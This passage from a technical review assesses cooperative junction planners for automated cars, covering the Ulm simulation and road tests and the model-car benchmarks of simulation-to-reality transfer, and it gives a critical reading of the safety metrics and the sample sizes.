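Klimke and colleagues compared the learned planner with the optimiser at a suburban T-junction in Ulm-Lehr, Germany, where a minor road joins a bending main road. They simulated 480 starting situations. 280 of them cover every combination of routes with up to two vehicles per approach and at least one conflict, and the other 200 are random, with up to eight vehicles in total. They ran the whole set once with only automated cars and again with half the vehicles human-driven. The simulated automated cars used the driving software of one of the real test cars. Everything ran in real time, so slow planning affected the results, but the simulation did not include radio delays.

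The main baseline was automated cars that followed the priority rules. They had the same driving software and shared view of the junction as the cooperating cars, so the comparison isolates the effect of cooperation.

When all cars were automated, both planners changed the crossing order in the vast majority of situations. Almost all cars on the side road crossed sooner and avoided most of their stops, while some on the main road took slightly longer. When humans drove half the vehicles, the planners found cooperative manoeuvres in only about a third of situations. The optimiser saved more time than the learned planner, and in mixed traffic it prevented clearly more stops on the side road.

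The charts of time savings include only situations in which at least one planner changed the order. In the others, the results hardly differed from the baseline, so the average saving over all the mixed-traffic situations would be roughly a third as large. But the simulations also understate the benefit in one way, because no new cars arrived and a car on the side road never waited longer than the few starting vehicles took to pass.

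For each situation, the researchers recorded the most critical moment of any vehicle. The table gives the share of situations that crossed each threshold.

| Traffic and planner | Time to collision under 1.5 s | Required braking over 3.4 m/s² | Post-encroachment time under 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All automated, no cooperation | 2.5% | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| All automated, learned planner | 1.7% | 2.5% | 7.3% |
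| All automated, optimiser | 2.9% | 12.6% | 35.1% |
| Half human-driven, no cooperation | 4.8% | 8.4% | 18.5% |
| Half human-driven, learned planner | 4.0% | 5.0% | 19.6% |
| Half human-driven, optimiser | 4.3% | 12.6% | 26.7% |

The optimiser raised most of these measures, in one case from 3.8% to 35.1%. It treats a gap of zero seconds between two cars as safe, so some of its time advantage comes from smaller gaps. Comparing both planners with the same minimum gap would show how much of the advantage remains.

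Klimke and colleagues write that both planners increased the share of critical situations, but their figures for the learned planner are mixed. With half the vehicles human-driven, it was below the baseline on two of the three measures. They excluded 14 situations because of software failures, leaving 466, so the fall in hard braking from 8.4% to 5.0% means 23 situations instead of 39. Short post-encroachment times rose from 18.5% to 19.6%, a difference of only five situations. Adding human drivers had a much larger effect on that measure, raising the baseline from 3.8% to 18.5%.

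### Three cars in public traffic

Klimke and colleagues then tested both planners at the same junction with three automated cars in public traffic. Roadside cameras, radar and lidar gave the server a view of the junction, and a 5G network connected the server to the cars with a delay of about 15 milliseconds. Safety drivers brought the cars to their starting points.

Every run used the same arrangement of three cars. One came along the main road from the north and had priority, another came from the east and was turning left, and the third came from the side road and was turning right. If the car from the north slows down, the other two can cross at the same time. The researchers ran this scenario five times under ordinary priority rules, 12 times with the optimiser and 20 times with the learned planner.

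With either planner, the two turning cars each saved about 7 seconds, while the car that gave up its priority rarely lost more than 2 seconds, so the three cars together saved about 12 seconds. Their average speed rose from less than 5 m/s to about 7.5 m/s, which indicates that they usually crossed without stopping.

The 7-second saving is large compared with the variation between runs, but the researchers chose this encounter because cooperation helps in it. If 10% of cars could cooperate, three cars meeting at random would all have that ability in one case out of 1,000. If 50% could, it would be one case out of eight. The typical saving per trip would therefore be much smaller. The baseline is also uncertain because it is the median of only five runs, and in one of them a car happened to cross about 3.5 seconds faster. The evaluation includes only runs in which the automated system engaged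 successfully, so it doesn't measure how often the system was available.

The researchers did not evaluate any safety metrics on the road. They explain that near-miss figures would have had little meaning because the three cars used different motion planners, which were not yet tuned to meet the time windows exactly. This is an important gap, because the windows keep two cars from being in the conflict zone at the same time. There were also too few runs to measure safety. Even if all 32 cooperative runs passed without a collision, the true collision rate could be as high as 9% by the rule of three.

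The planners also left out pedestrians and cyclists, so a person on the crossing would not affect the planned order. Only the car's own software or the safety driver could react to that person.

### What happened when policies left the simulator

In *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 1:18-scale cars to measure how much performance a policy loses when it moves from simulation to real vehicles. The Ulm test doesn't measure this because its encounters on the road differed from those in simulation. The researchers trained policies with MAPPO at a simulated intersection, then ran them without further training in three environments, from matching starting positions. The first was the training simulator, and the second was a "digital twin", a more detailed simulation fitted to recordings of the model cars, with sensor errors and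 delays. The third was the laboratory, where a ceiling camera located the cars and a computer outside the cars ran the policy.

| Environment | Collisions per 100 m driven | Distance outside the lane per 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| Training simulator | 0.37 | 46 m |
| Digital twin | 2.10 | 39 m |
| Laboratory | 4.49 | 41 m |

Collisions were 12 times as frequent in the laboratory as in the training simulator. Three cars cover about 39 metres in an 18-second run, so the laboratory rate works out to nearly two collisions per run. The researchers had tried five cars but limited the test to three because the five collided so often.

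Most of the relative increase appeared in the digital twin, so a more realistic simulation can reveal many of the problems without real cars. The further rise in the laboratory is less certain, because the difference of 2.4 collisions has a standard error of about 1.3. The 27 runs in each environment also came from only three trained policies in all.

The policies also drove poorly in the training simulator, where the cars were partly outside their lane for almost half the distance. The policies had trained only at the intersection, but the test map included a highway loop and ramps. Better policies might lose less performance outside that simulator. Varying friction, delays and sensor errors during training can also prepare a policy for real vehicles, but Beerwerth and colleagues did not test this.

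Other recent trials use model cars too. *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a 1:15 scale copy of a real four-way junction, measuring 6 by 5.5 metres. Each car has a depth camera and an onboard computer, so it can use its own sensors instead of a ceiling camera. The parts for each car, including these, cost about $1,500. In *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (2026), connected model cars drove through a junction with no traffic lights and did not stop.

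None of these trials came closer to real road conditions than the one in Ulm. Model cars can test planning and communication, but friction, inertia and delays affect them differently from full-size vehicles, and those used by Beerwerth and colleagues drove at less than 2 m/s. Yu and colleagues used a full-size car on a campus in 2026, but the other car in that test was virtual.
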